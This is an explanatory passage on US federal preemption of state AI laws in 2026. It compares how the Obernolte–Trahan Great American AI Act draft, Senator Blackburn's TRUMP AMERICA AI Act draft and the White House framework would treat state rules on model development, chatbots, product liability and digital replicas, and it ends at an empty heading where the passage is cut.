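# The Great American AI Act compared with the Blackburn draft and the White House framework: federal preemption of state AI laws in 2026

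## What are the three proposals, and what does preemption mean?

In the United States, Congress and the state legislatures can both pass laws on artificial intelligence. In 2024, forty-one states passed 107 laws that dealt directly with AI, according to a New York University count cited in *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?* (Fu and Phillips-Robins, 2025). Most of these laws were narrow. For instance, twenty-two states barred the use of AI to make child sexual abuse material or other nonconsensual sexual images. Only Colorado put broad duties on AI developers. Congress had no general AI statute, and the larger AI companies wanted one national standard instead of many state ones.

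Three proposals from 2026, none of them enacted, call for federal law to displace some of these state laws. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, wrote the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act (the Blackburn draft). The White House issued a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence (the White House framework). Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026 (the Obernolte–Trahan draft).

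*Preemption* means that federal law displaces state law. It takes very different forms in practice, and much of the argument over the three proposals is about which form each one would create.

### How federal law displaces state law

Congress's power to preempt state law comes from the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, which makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land" and binds state judges to it even when state law conflicts. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2023) describes the two standard types, express and implied. In *express* preemption, a federal statute contains a clause describing the state laws it displaces. In *implied* preemption, the statute has no such clause, or none that fits, and a court concludes from its structure and purpose that Congress meant to displace state law. The court may find that federal regulation is so pervasive that it leaves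 the states no room, as the Supreme Court has found for nuclear safety, that nobody could obey both laws at once, or that the state law obstructs Congress's goals.

A statute with a preemption clause can also preempt state law by implication. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court held that a federal car-safety scheme displaced injury claims that the statute's preemption clause did not expressly reach. An AI bill may therefore displace more state law than its preemption clause covers. But courts have often presumed that Congress does not mean to override the states' traditional powers over health, safety and welfare unless it makes that purpose clear. It is hard to say how much this presumption would protect state AI laws, because the Supreme Court has applied it inconsistently, and since a 2016 decision several federal appeals courts have held that it no longer applies to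 express clauses.

The wording of a preemption clause can decide whether a state law survives. When Congress largely deregulated air travel in 1978, it kept states from regulating it again by barring them from enforcing any law "related to a price, route, or service" of an airline. A state later tried to enforce guidelines on the content and format of fare advertisements. The Supreme Court held that the clause preempted the guidelines because they referred to fares and were likely to affect them significantly, even though they didn't set fares. In a railroad safety statute, Congress instead used the word "covering", which the Court read more narrowly. Under that statute, a federal rule displaces a state rule only if it addresses substantially the whole subject of the state rule. Drafters reuse such phrases in new statutes, and courts tend to give them the same meaning.

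A federal *floor* sets a minimum standard and lets states require more, while a federal *ceiling* prevents them from requiring more. Congress has often built ceilings by forbidding state requirements "in addition to, or different than" the federal ones, and the Supreme Court has held that these words displace a state rule even where a company could comply with both. One bill can contain both floors and ceilings. The law firm Latham & Watkins, in *Trump Administration Takes Major Steps Toward Comprehensive Federal AI Regulation* (2026), points to a title of the Blackburn draft on children's online safety that works as a floor because it would displace conflicting state laws but let states protect minors more strictly.

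Most preemption clauses come with a *savings clause*, which lists state laws or remedies that the federal statute leaves in force. Some savings clauses protect whole categories of state law, while others protect only the right to sue under it. Their effect depends greatly on the exact wording, according to an explainer from Duke University (2022). The category that comes up most in the AI debate is the *generally applicable law*, which covers conduct whether or not AI is involved, such as a law on fraud or negligence. For example, using a cloned voice to swindle a pensioner is fraud under a statute that may never mention AI, and a savings clause for generally applicable laws would leave that statute in force.

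Congress can give any of these provisions a *sunset*, a date on which it lapses unless Congress renews it. When a preemption clause lapses, the states regain their power to regulate.

### A moratorium and a federal replacement

The 2025 debate was mostly about a *moratorium*, a period in which states may not enforce their AI laws and no federal rules take their place. Under a replacement, Congress regulates the companies itself, and its rules override the states' rules. Fu and Phillips-Robins argue that the moratorium debate went wrong by treating preemption in the abstract, as if the only choice were whether states should be free to act. They find that when Congress has preempted state law on a new technology, it has typically put a federal rule in its place, and that writing that rule has helped to settle which state powers to preempt.

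Their history also shows that a replacement can be strict or lax. For nutrition labels, Congress wrote tough federal rules that states could enforce but not change. Less than a month after Vermont's law requiring labels on genetically modified food took effect, Congress barred such state laws and substituted what Fu and Phillips-Robins call a far weaker standard. To judge a bill that replaces state law rather than suspending it, a reader therefore also needs to know what federal duties it imposes.

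It is unclear whether Congress may pass a bare moratorium. Fu and Phillips-Robins read the Supreme Court as having held that Congress cannot bar states from legislating in a field unless it also creates a federal scheme that regulates private actors. The Congressional Research Service describes the rule, from *Murphy v. National Collegiate Athletic Association* (2018), in terms that a moratorium might meet more easily. Congress may regulate individuals but may not give orders to states, so a preemption clause must give private parties a right or place a restriction on them. The 1978 airline clause looks like an order to the states, but the Court read it as giving airlines a federal right to do business subject only to certain federal constraints. A defender of an AI moratorium could claim the same sort of right for AI developers. A critic could reply that airlines still faced federal constraints,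 whereas the AI moratorium would have supplied none. No court has had to decide the question because the moratorium never became law.

The policy arguments over preemption are older than AI. Supporters want uniform rules, written by federal experts, for companies that sell nationally. Opponents want states to be able to try different things, and they think state governments answer more directly to the people the rules protect. Fu and Phillips-Robins think the answer depends on the activity. They find the case for federal rules strongest for *development*, the work a company does on an AI model before releasing it, because the market is national, the models are much alike, and the gravest risks concern national security. They think states are better placed to regulate much of *deployment*, the model's release and later use, because states already know their local housing or insurance markets.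 This distinction appears throughout the 2026 proposals. The White House would keep states from regulating development, and the preemption section of the Obernolte–Trahan draft is headed "Federalization of State laws regulating artificial intelligence model development".

### The moratorium vote of July 2025

The moratorium began in the House of Representatives as a clause in President Trump's large tax and spending bill. The original wording, quoted in Hung's *State Autonomy in AI Governance* (2026), would have barred state and local governments for ten years from enforcing any law "regulating artificial intelligence models, artificial intelligence systems, or automated decision systems", even if that law did not conflict with a federal one. Before the bill left the House, lawmakers narrowed the clause slightly by exempting state laws that impose criminal penalties, according to IAPP, an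 association of privacy professionals. The House passed the bill on 22 May 2025 by 215 votes to 214.

The Senate replaced the flat ban with a condition on federal money, but the amount at stake is disputed. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that the Senate text would have barred states that regulate AI only from a new $500 million fund for AI infrastructure. Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee and a leading opponent, said it put $42 billion in broadband grants at risk, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*. The amount matters because a state could forgo a share of $500 million with little difficulty, while putting $42 billion at risk would have made the condition close to a ban.

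Blackburn worked out a revised version of the moratorium with its champion, Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee. She backed out during the final voting session and joined the Democrats in moving to delete the provision, according to Andrews in *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through*. The operative text of their amendment, as printed by the U.S. Senate, reads "Strike section 40012." Senators agreed to it by 99 votes to 1 on 1 July 2025, in what Bill Sponsor's *Senate Amendment 2814 to Senate Amendment 2360* (2025) lists as Record Vote 363.

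Later accounts of this vote differ. Hung writes that the Senate struck the House clause, section 43201(c), but the amendment refers to section 40012, the Senate's own provision, which included the funding condition and was milder than the ban the House had passed. The law firm Fisher Phillips describes a five-year pause, reduced from ten, while the Commerce Committee and Insurance Journal both give ten years. The shorter figure probably comes from the Blackburn–Cruz compromise.

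The margin is also a poor measure of how many senators oppose preemption. Thom Tillis of North Carolina cast the only vote to keep the provision, so Cruz must have voted to delete it. Cantwell welcomed the result and said it would allow senators to work together on a federal framework.

### The defense bill and the executive order

Republican leaders tried again within five months. *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*, from the Center for American Progress, cites press reports that by 17 November 2025 House Republican leaders were considering a preemption clause in the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense bill that Congress treats as must-pass. That month, Trump urged Congress to put a federal standard in the defense bill or pass one separately, and David Sacks, the White House's lead adviser on AI, pressed for the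 clause until the last moment, according to Fisher Phillips.

In a letter published by the Office of Representative Doris Matsui (2025), opponents in Congress told the leaders of both chambers that they objected to the defense-bill plan and to an executive order the White House was then considering. They cited the July vote as the Senate's rejection of "this same AI moratorium concept". Several Republican lawmakers and governors also opposed the plan, as Broadband Breakfast noted in *Scalise* (2025). On 2 December, Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, conceded that the defense bill "wasn't the best place" for the provision. He added that its supporters were still looking at other places, as Bloomberg Government reported in *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025).

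Trump signed the executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), nine days later, on 11 December 2025. An executive order instructs federal officials but is not a statute, and this one left every state AI law in force. Trump gave the Attorney General thirty days to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He gave the Secretary of Commerce ninety days to publish a list of "onerous" state laws and to make states with such laws ineligible for part of their federal broadband money. The Senate had rejected much the same funding condition in July. Trump also directed the heads of the Federal Communications Commission and the Federal Trade Commission to examine how federal reporting standards and existing consumer law might preempt certain state requirements.

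The order presents these steps as stopgaps until Congress sets a national standard. Section 8 directs two presidential advisers, one for AI and cryptocurrency and one for science and technology, to prepare a legislative recommendation for a uniform federal framework. The framework would preempt state AI laws that conflict with the order's policy of sustaining American dominance in AI through "minimally burdensome" regulation. The recommendation was not to propose preempting otherwise lawful state laws on child safety, on data centers and computing infrastructure (apart from general permitting reforms), or on state governments' own purchase and use of AI.

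### Two discussion drafts and a set of recommendations

Blackburn's proposal came first. On 19 December 2025, eight days after the order, she published a summary of a bill to codify it (Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, *Blackburn Unveils National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). The draft text followed on 18 March 2026. Its name, "TRUMP AMERICA AI", is an acronym whose full form includes "Eliminating Regulatory Interstate Chaos". Blackburn says she wants "one federal rulebook for AI" that protects children, creators, conservatives and communities while the country wins the global race for AI (Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, *Blackburn Releases Discussion Draft of National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The draft has 291 pages and seventeen titles, and incorporates several existing bills, including ones on chatbots for minors and digital copies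 of a performer's voice.

According to an unnamed source in Axios' *Blackburn rolls out updated AI plan in bid to lead Trump's agenda*, Blackburn had been working with the White House on the text and expected further negotiation. The bill is still hers rather than the administration's. The White House published its own document two days later, on 20 March, and the two disagree on at least one large question, whether training AI on copyrighted work is lawful.

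The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is the recommendation that section 8 of the order called for. It is four pages long, according to eWeek's *Trump Releases Federal AI Blueprint to Shape US Tech Policy* (2026), and lists no individual author. Every page is labeled "Legislative Recommendations", and most of its points begin "Congress should". It is not a bill, so it has no definitions, penalties or effective dates. The last of its seven parts deals with preemption. The accompanying announcement, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Unveils National AI Legislative Framework* (2026), lists only the other six as objectives, then adds that the framework "can succeed only if it is applied uniformly across the United States". The administration hoped to turn the framework into legislation "in the coming months".

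Obernolte and Trahan released their draft of the Great American AI Act on 4 June 2026. It is 269 pages long (Broadband Breakfast, *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*, 2026). Its four titles cover the governance of the most advanced AI models, the workforce, cybersecurity, and research and international cooperation. Obernolte said its purpose was to create a clear federal framework that promotes innovation and protects Americans from emerging risks (Office of Representative Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026). The sponsors asked researchers, companies, workers and the public for comments before introducing a bill.

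The sponsors of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* had not formally introduced it when the law firm DLA Piper published *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), the day after the draft's release. The first page of the House print could mislead a reader because it includes the stock line that Obernolte "introduced the following bill", which went to a committee. But the page is marked "DISCUSSION DRAFT", and the bill number, the committee's name and the statement of purpose are all blank. Blackburn had not introduced her draft either when Latham & Watkins wrote on 26 March.

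After a bill is introduced, both chambers must pass it in identical form, and the president must sign it or Congress must override a veto. A preemption clause displaces no state law until the bill becomes law. Latham & Watkins advised companies to assume that state AI laws remain enforceable unless a federal law or a court ruling changes that.

| Document | Date of release | Author | Legal form | Length |
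| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blackburn draft | 18 March 2026 | Sen. Marsha Blackburn (R-Tenn.) | Senate discussion draft | 291 pages |
| White House framework | 20 March 2026 | The White House | Non-binding recommendations to Congress | 4 pages |
| Obernolte–Trahan draft | 4 June 2026 | Reps. Jay Obernolte (R-Calif.) and Lori Trahan (D-Mass.) | House discussion draft | 269 pages |

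## Which state laws would the Great American AI Act block?

The Obernolte–Trahan draft would block state laws on how companies build AI models but leave in force most state laws on how people sell and use them. Under Section 121, no state or local government could "establish, continue in effect, or enforce" a law or regulation "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". This ban would also cover laws that states have already passed, and it would lapse after three years unless Congress renewed it.

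### What counts as development

Throughout the Act, an *artificial intelligence model* means a set of weights, which are the numbers that machine learning calculates from training data and that determine the software's output for a particular input. Besides its model, a chatbot has a user interface, filters and standing instructions, which a company can change without changing the weights. The definition sets no minimum size, so it covers the largest language models but also a bank's credit-scoring formula if the bank derived it from past loans by machine learning.

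A *developer* is a person or organization that sets the objectives of a model's training and carries out or directs that training before deployment. Anyone who *fine-tunes* an existing model, which means training it further for a particular purpose, becomes the developer of the fine-tuned version. For example, a hospital that trained a freely available model on its own patient records would be a developer, and no state could enforce a law specifically regulating that training.

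*Development* means what a developer does, or directs others to do, with respect to a model before deploying it. The draft's examples are setting training objectives, training or substantially modifying the weights, and evaluating a model before deployment and deciding whether it meets the safety or capability thresholds for release. The last example matters most for AI safety laws because it would prevent a state from ordering a pre-release safety test or setting the pass mark. The draft introduces the examples with "including", so other work before release can count too.

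Development ends when someone *deploys* the model, which in section 121 means making it "available for use, copying, or combination with other software". Under the Act's general definitions in section 101, a company deploys a frontier model by making it available to a third party, unless the third party receives it to develop or assess it. Section 121 contains neither limit. A company that lends an unreleased model to an outside testing firm has therefore not deployed it under section 101, but arguably has under section 121, so the states' authority would begin with the outside test. The sponsors are unlikely to have wanted that result, but the wording doesn't rule it out.

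### What the savings clauses protect

One savings clause preserves state laws "of general applicability" and existing remedies under the common law, the judge-made law behind most injury claims. The clause leaves states considerable indirect influence over AI development. A legislature could not require a developer to run a particular safety test, but an injured person could still sue the developer for negligently failing to run it, and a large award would give other developers a reason to test. *Frequently Asked Questions* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026) lists product liability claims among those preserved, along with general laws on civil rights, labor, copyright, child sexual abuse material and consumer privacy.

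The draft does not define "general applicability", however, and a general law can contain a rule about AI. Suppose a state privacy statute covers every large business, but one provision restricts the use of personal data to train AI models. A court would have to decide whether to judge general applicability by the whole statute or by that provision alone.

Another savings clause protects state laws on activities "occurring upon or after the deployment" of a model. It expressly covers laws on the distribution, offering or use of any system, product or service that incorporates a model or derives from one. The word "upon" extends the protection to state laws governing the moment of release.

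The remaining savings clause protects powers that the Act itself would give to states. State attorneys general could choose to receive safety reports from developers and could help enforce the federal duties. The clause also protects any state law that supports those powers, such as a rule on how an attorney general's staff must handle confidential reports.

All three clauses begin "Nothing in this section", so they limit only section 121. If a state law conflicted with a federal duty elsewhere in the Act, a court could still find implied preemption, as the Supreme Court did in the *Geier* car-safety case.

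### Four invented state laws

Some state laws fall clearly on one side of the line. Others would need a court ruling.

| Invented state law | Likely result under section 121 |
| --- | --- |
| Developers must test each model for its usefulness in making biological weapons before releasing it | Blocked |
| Developers must publish a safety report on the day they release a model | Uncertain |
| Developers must limit their own employees' use of a model they have not released | Uncertain |
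| Chatbots must tell users that they are not human | Survives |

The testing law is an easy case because the draft names pre-release evaluation as development. A state might try to get around the bar by forbidding the sale of untested models. On its face, such a ban regulates "distribution" and "offering", which the draft leaves to the states. But in *Congress Should Do Something*, a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, Bullock (2026) doubts that courts would let states avoid preemption by rewording their laws. Bullock cites *National Meat Association v. Harris*, in which the Supreme Court held that federal law preempted California's ban on selling meat from certain pigs. The Court reasoned that the ban "functions as a command to slaughterhouses", which states had no power to regulate. The comparison is inexact because the federal meat statute had a broader preemption clause than section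 121.

It is harder to tell whether the Act would block a requirement to publish a safety report. A company publishes the report "upon" deployment, which favors the state, but the report mostly describes work done before release, so a state can control that work by dictating what the report must contain. A law that only makes companies publish the results of whatever tests they ran has a fair chance of surviving, but one that demands the results of a named test forces them to run that test during development. The sponsors seem to count some disclosure laws as regulation of development. Trahan's office lists a California law that makes developers post summaries of their training data among those the draft would preempt, even though posting a summary doesn't change the training.

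Whether the draft would block the state law on internal use depends on what "available for use" means. A company's staff may use a new model, for instance to write software, well before any customer can. If making a model available to employees is enough, the company has already deployed it and the state can regulate what the employees do with it. The absence of "third party" from section 121 supports this reading, because courts often presume that Congress had a reason for including a phrase in one section and omitting it from another. A strong argument against this reading is that engineers must be able to use a model to evaluate it, so a company would deploy nearly every model before evaluating it, and the draft's third example of development would cover almost nothing. A court that wanted to give that example some effect would probably require availability to outsiders. Because the definition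 of development covers anything a developer does with a model before deployment, the court might then treat internal use as development and block the state law.

The chatbot disclosure law survives because it governs a service that incorporates a model, and companies can comply by putting a label on the screen. DLA Piper expects the draft not to affect laws on companion bots and commercial chatbots. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* is more cautious. It says a law on how companies offer chatbots to the public would be easier to preserve than one requiring changes to how they train, test or design the model before release.

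Section 121 also doesn't settle which version of a model counts when a company updates it after release. American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* points out that frontier systems keep changing after deployment, through fine-tuning, updates and integration into other products. The draft partly addresses this by treating a fine-tuned model as having its own developer, which suggests that each new version goes through its own development and deployment. But a state might order companies to correct a dangerous flaw within thirty days of learning about it. That duty would arise after one version's deployment, and a company may be able to meet it only by training the next version.

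### Models that would face neither set of rules

Section 121 covers "any" AI model, but the draft's federal duties on transparency, incident reporting and audits apply only to frontier developers. A frontier developer is a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and, with its affiliates, had more than $50 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. For every other developer, including the hospital that fine-tunes a model and the bank with its credit-scoring formula, the draft would remove state rules on development without replacing them with federal ones. The clause does not limit preemption to frontier models, although American Action Forum describes it that way. Such a limit would remove most of the mismatch.

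Part of the gap is deliberate. Trahan's office notes that California's law on training-data summaries has no size threshold, so startups and open-source developers must comply along with the largest companies. The draft would focus transparency reporting on frontier developers and exempt these smaller ones. The burden on smaller developers is a stronger reason to spare them federal paperwork than to keep every state from regulating their development work, although a supporter could reply that startups are least able to follow fifty sets of rules.

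*Congress moves at tech pace* (2026), a post from the Canary Institute, points out that a company with rich investors and no sales could train a frontier model and owe none of these duties. Its example is SSI, the AI company co-founded by Ilya Sutskever, which it describes as last valued at $32 billion. A policy of sparing small developers doesn't explain this gap. The frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois apply a revenue test only to their heavier duties, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. The act would therefore free such a company from state transparency and reporting duties without imposing federal ones.

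States could still apply their general laws to all of these developers and regulate the deployment and use of their models. The draft's ban on retaliating against whistleblowers would also cover them, since it applies to employers generally.

### The dispute over breadth

Much of the disagreement about section 121 is over the phrase "specifically regulating", which the draft does not define. Bullock reports that no existing preemption statute uses the phrase, so no precedent directly addresses it. It is clearly narrower than "related to" in the 1978 airline law. Bullock thinks it is broader than "expressly regulates" in the federal spam email law, which displaces a state law only if the state law's text names the forbidden subject.

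When applying similar language in other statutes, courts have looked at what a state law does in practice. Bullock argues that if they did the same here, section 121 would probably block any law that companies could realistically obey only by changing how they develop models, even if the law is written as a rule on deployment. That could endanger child-safety laws for chatbots if training turned out to be the only practical way to make a chatbot safe enough.

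Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, goes further in *How the Great American AI Act Harms Workers, Children, and Civil Rights* (2026). It argues that only a developer can fix a biased or dangerous model, because the companies that deploy it have no access to the training data or the weights. On this view, a state that can't regulate development can't effectively stop a hiring algorithm from discriminating or a chatbot from encouraging suicide. A state could forbid employers to use AI in hiring at all, but ARI considers that blunt and unlikely. ARI also argues that developers often can't explain why a model produced a certain output, so the training records, which only the developer has, may be the only way to find out what went wrong.

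*A Missing Word Makes a Big Difference*, an essay in the Substack newsletter Out of Control, accuses Bullock of repeatedly writing "AI development" where the draft has AI *model* development, which makes an "extremely narrow" clause look sweeping. By the essay's estimate, people and companies build hundreds of thousands of AI systems a year, and probably millions, while only a few companies train the most advanced models. State laws often use "developer" for whoever builds the finished system, and much of that work counts as deployment under section 121. Many chatbot operators never train a model, and operators can meet child-safety rules with output filters, age settings, parental controls, referrals to crisis services and human review.

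The essay's argument about chatbots is stronger than ARI's. ARI is wrong that companies can make important fixes only during development, because a filter can stop a conversation about suicide methods without any retraining. Section 121 also refers only to models, whereas the 2025 moratorium Congress considered referred to systems too, and the section expressly leaves systems, products and services to the states once a model is deployed.

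But the essay makes model development sound rarer than it is under the draft. It says that a cutting-edge model costs hundreds of millions of dollars and that dozens of significant new frontier models appear each year. Section 121 also covers other models, and it counts anyone who fine-tunes a model as a developer. If an employer fine-tuned a model to rank job applicants, a state could regulate how the employer used the rankings but could not specifically regulate the fine-tuning. The essay concedes that the draft would probably preempt some California rules on training data.

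ARI's argument about evidence also holds. Output filters don't reveal how a company trained its model, and a state law requiring developers to keep training records for investigators would closely resemble a law specifically regulating development. A person suing under the common law could ask a court for any records the developer had kept, but the state could not use an AI-specific law to require developers to keep them.

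The draft's findings give the narrow reading some support. They describe the section's purpose as preempting state regulation "specifically targeting" model development, and the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office uses the same two words. A child-safety law that incidentally requires a company to retrain its chatbot does not obviously target model development. However, the operative sentence uses the word "regulating", and a court would start with that sentence.

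### Objections from the other direction

If the narrow reading is right, section 121 would do little for companies that want one national rulebook. The essay in Out of Control classifies most state AI law as regulation of systems and their uses, which would stay in force. A business selling a hiring tool nationwide would still have to follow each state's rules on automated hiring. This is much less than the 2025 moratorium, which Obernolte supported, offered such companies. The best defense of the narrower clause is Fu and Phillips-Robins's argument for leaving much of deployment to the states.

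The Future of Privacy Forum sees uncertainty as the larger problem. Many state laws don't separate development from deployment. They put duties on developers and deployers together, or require documents and risk assessments before the release of a system that employers will later use in hiring. A court would have to examine each duty in such a law, and until it ruled, companies would not know which duties still applied. Clearer drafting by the states would help with future laws, and the essay in Out of Control reasonably argues that a state that writes its law to regulate deployment is following the federal design, not evading it. But the uncertainty would remain for laws written before the federal distinction existed.

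### Proposals to narrow the clause

Bullock proposes what he calls one-to-one preemption, in which Congress would displace state AI laws only on the subjects where the draft creates federal duties: catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. He considers this a "very reasonable compromise" and expects that it would lead many of the draft's opponents, including child-safety advocates, to support the bill or at least stay neutral. He suggests that if the sponsors believe section 121 already works this way, they should amend it to make that clear.

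The sponsors moved in this direction on 23 July 2026, seven weeks after releasing the draft, when they and four colleagues introduced its frontier-model provisions as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. Representative Scott Peters, a California Democrat and cosponsor, credited input from researchers, experts and civil society advocates for the improvements, according to the Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The House referred the bill to two committees the same day, as LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records.

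The new bill would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency for frontier AI, third-party auditing and verification, or incident reporting, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan. The preemption clause no longer covers AI development in general. The savings clause still preserves general laws and rules on deployers and users, and now also preserves laws protecting minors and states' rules on their own purchase and use of AI. The bill also drops the revenue floor for its basic duties, so they would apply to any company in interstate or foreign commerce that trains a frontier model, even if it had sold nothing.

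This wording would change the results for the invented laws. It would clearly block a required safety report on catastrophic risk, whereas the June draft left that uncertain. The June draft would plainly block a duty on developers to run their own tests before release, but that duty might survive under this wording because it is not a transparency, auditing or reporting duty. The same goes for a limit on employees' use of an unreleased model, although a duty to report on that use would probably be blocked. States could also regulate how the hospital fine-tunes its model, as long as the hospital's work was unrelated to catastrophic risk at the frontier.

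The summary of the redraft says the bar applies to "new" obligations, but also gives three existing state laws as examples of its targets. ARI acknowledged that the sponsors had addressed some critical concerns, but said that the clause still left "a serious hole in regulatory oversight" and that drafting problems could make it broader than intended. The Canary Institute's post points out that neither the bill nor the June draft ties the preemption to the federal duties. If a court struck down the transparency duties, for instance on free-speech grounds, the bar on state laws could remain in force without any federal transparency duties. The post suggests that adding one sentence would fix this.

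## Which state laws would the Blackburn draft block?

The Blackburn draft would block few state AI laws. In her office's March announcement, Senator Marsha Blackburn praises Trump for asking Congress to "solve the patchwork of state laws" and calls her bill "the solution America needs", but the announcement's long list of provisions doesn't mention preemption. The bill's clearest limit on state law applies only to new state rights to sue over *digital replicas*, which are realistic computer-generated copies of a person's voice or appearance. Its clauses on children's online safety, chatbots and product liability leave states largely free to pass stricter laws.

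### What section 1701 preserves

The last title of the *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act* (2026), in the text published by the Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, opens with section 1701, headed "Preemption". The section is a savings clause, not a list of the state laws that the bill displaces. Nothing in the Act "shall preempt any generally applicable law", including the common law and any "scheme of sectoral governance", which presumably means a state's rules for an industry such as insurance. The section also covers laws that "may address artificial intelligence".

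That last phrase has two possible readings. *Trump America AI Act Bill Sets Direction for Future US AI Regulation* (2026), from the law firm Fox Rothschild, reads it broadly and lists "laws addressing artificial intelligence" among those the bill would not preempt. That reading could protect even a statute written solely for AI. On the narrower reading, a law must be generally applicable to qualify, and it stays protected if part of it deals with AI, such as an insurance code that bars unfair discrimination in premiums and has one paragraph on algorithms.

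The narrower reading, that section 1701 protects only generally applicable laws, is probably right. The phrase about AI follows the word "including", so the laws it describes are examples of generally applicable law. Section 1701 also applies "notwithstanding any other provision of this Act", so if it protected AI-specific laws, it would cancel the bill's own preemption clause on digital replicas. Courts try to avoid readings that leave a clause without effect.

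Section 1701 is a savings clause, so it does not block the state laws that fall outside it. A statute aimed only at AI would lack the section's protection, but it would remain in force unless another clause preempted it or a court found implied preemption. Section 121 of the Obernolte–Trahan draft, by contrast, blocks a whole category of state laws unless a savings clause protects them.

Even for general laws, the guarantee might not be absolute. The car-safety statute in *Geier* also had a savings clause for common-law claims, and the Supreme Court still found implied preemption. A court would find it harder to reach that result under section 1701, which rules out preemption by anything in the Act. The car statute provided only that obeying a federal safety standard did not exempt a company from common-law liability.

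### The clauses in individual titles

Several of the older bills in the draft have their own clauses on state law. According to Roll Call's *AI draft bill would revamp online landscape* (2026), the incorporated bills had generally not gone through markup in the current Congress, the stage when committee members amend a bill and vote on it. The drafters did not fully reconcile the bills. Title III repeals Section 230, the 1996 law that shields online platforms from liability for what their users post, but section 422, in the next title, disclaims any change to that law.

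| Provision | Subject | Operative words | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Section 441 | Children's online safety | Preempts a state law "only to the extent that" it conflicts with the title | Floor |
| Section 505(e) | AI chatbots | Preserves state laws "at least as protective of users" | Floor |
| Section 734 | Product liability for AI | "supersedes State law only where State law conflicts" | Probably a floor |
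| Section 1202(g) | Digital replicas | Preempts "any cause of action under State law" for replicas in expressive works, with exceptions | Ceiling on most new claims |

**Children's online safety.** Section 441 also allows state laws that give "greater protection to minors" than Title IV does. For example, the title would require platforms to offer minors a way to limit their time online, and a state could go further by requiring a default limit of one hour. The clause is harder to apply where people disagree about what protects a child. If a state law let parents read a teenager's private messages, people would disagree about whether it protected the teenager or invaded their privacy, and a court would have to decide whether it counted as greater protection.

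Section 441 would probably affect few AI laws. Title IV covers social media, online games, messaging apps and video streaming, and a stand-alone chatbot doesn't fit easily into any of these categories.

Section 419 would separately bar state attorneys general from using a breach of the title's federal duty of care as the basis for liability in a suit under state law. That duty requires platforms to take reasonable care to prevent certain harms to minors. However, section 441 would seem to let a state write a similar or stricter duty into its own statute.

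**Chatbots.** Title V would require chatbot companies to check users' ages and keep minors away from AI companions. Section 505(e), which applies to this title, does not expressly preempt state laws. A state law weaker than Title V would lose the section's protection, but it would be preempted only if it conflicted with the federal rules.

The invented law from the previous section makes chatbots tell users they are not human. Title V would require that notice at the start of each conversation and every thirty minutes. If the state required only one notice, its law would be less protective but would not conflict with Title V, because a company that followed the federal rule would also satisfy the state rule. A state law guaranteeing sixteen-year-olds access to AI companions would conflict with the draft, because section 504 forbids companies to give them that access.

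Title I, which would impose a general duty of care on chatbot developers, has no clause displacing state law. It directs the Federal Trade Commission to set "minimum reasonable safeguards", and the word "minimum" suggests that states could require more.

**Product liability.** Title VII would create a federal right to sue over harm caused by AI products. Unlike section 441, section 734 does not expressly allow states to set stricter rules, so it is less certain that they could. Other parts of the title imply that state claims would continue. Section 721, for example, forbids contract terms that unreasonably limit a company's liability under the title "or applicable State law". The reference to state law would make little sense if the federal right replaced state claims.

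The title might give some state laws more force. Under section 711, a court must treat an AI product as defective if it violates an applicable product safety statute, at least for the risks the statute was meant to reduce. The section doesn't require the statute to be federal, so a state AI safety law could help an injured person win a federal case.

A company could argue that a state law holding deployers liable obstructs section 732. That section requires the court to dismiss the deployer, the business that used or operated the AI product, when the developer is in the case and able to pay, unless the deployer is itself at fault. This argument is weak because the dismissal rule applies only to suits under the federal title. Section 1701 would also protect the ordinary common law of product liability, so section 734 would matter mainly for state liability statutes written specifically for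 AI.

**Digital replicas.** Section 1202(g) preempts any state-law *cause of action*, meaning a legal ground for a lawsuit, that protects a person's voice or likeness against a digital replica "in an expressive work". Title XII does not define that phrase. It would surely cover a film or a song, but probably not a scam call in a cloned voice. Because the clause refers to causes of action, it doesn't clearly preempt criminal laws or labeling rules.

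The exceptions are large. States would keep every cause of action that existed on the day before enactment regarding a digital replica or a tool capable of making one. They could also keep existing statutes that specifically regulate sexually explicit or election-related replicas, and pass new ones.

The clause would therefore freeze most existing differences between states. An actor in a state that already had a replica law could sue under both that law and the federal one. A state without one could no longer create the same right for films and songs. It is unclear what would happen if a state later doubled the damages under its old law, because a court might treat the amended claim as a new one.

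Section 1701 probably narrows this ceiling further. After enactment, a state might adopt a general law letting people control the use of their identity, whether in a drawing, by an impersonator or through AI. Section 1202(g) would seem to preempt that law as applied to digital replicas in films. But section 1701 overrides the rest of the Act and would probably preserve the law because it is generally applicable. The ceiling would then apply mostly to new statutes aimed specifically at digital replicas.

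### Catastrophic risk from frontier models

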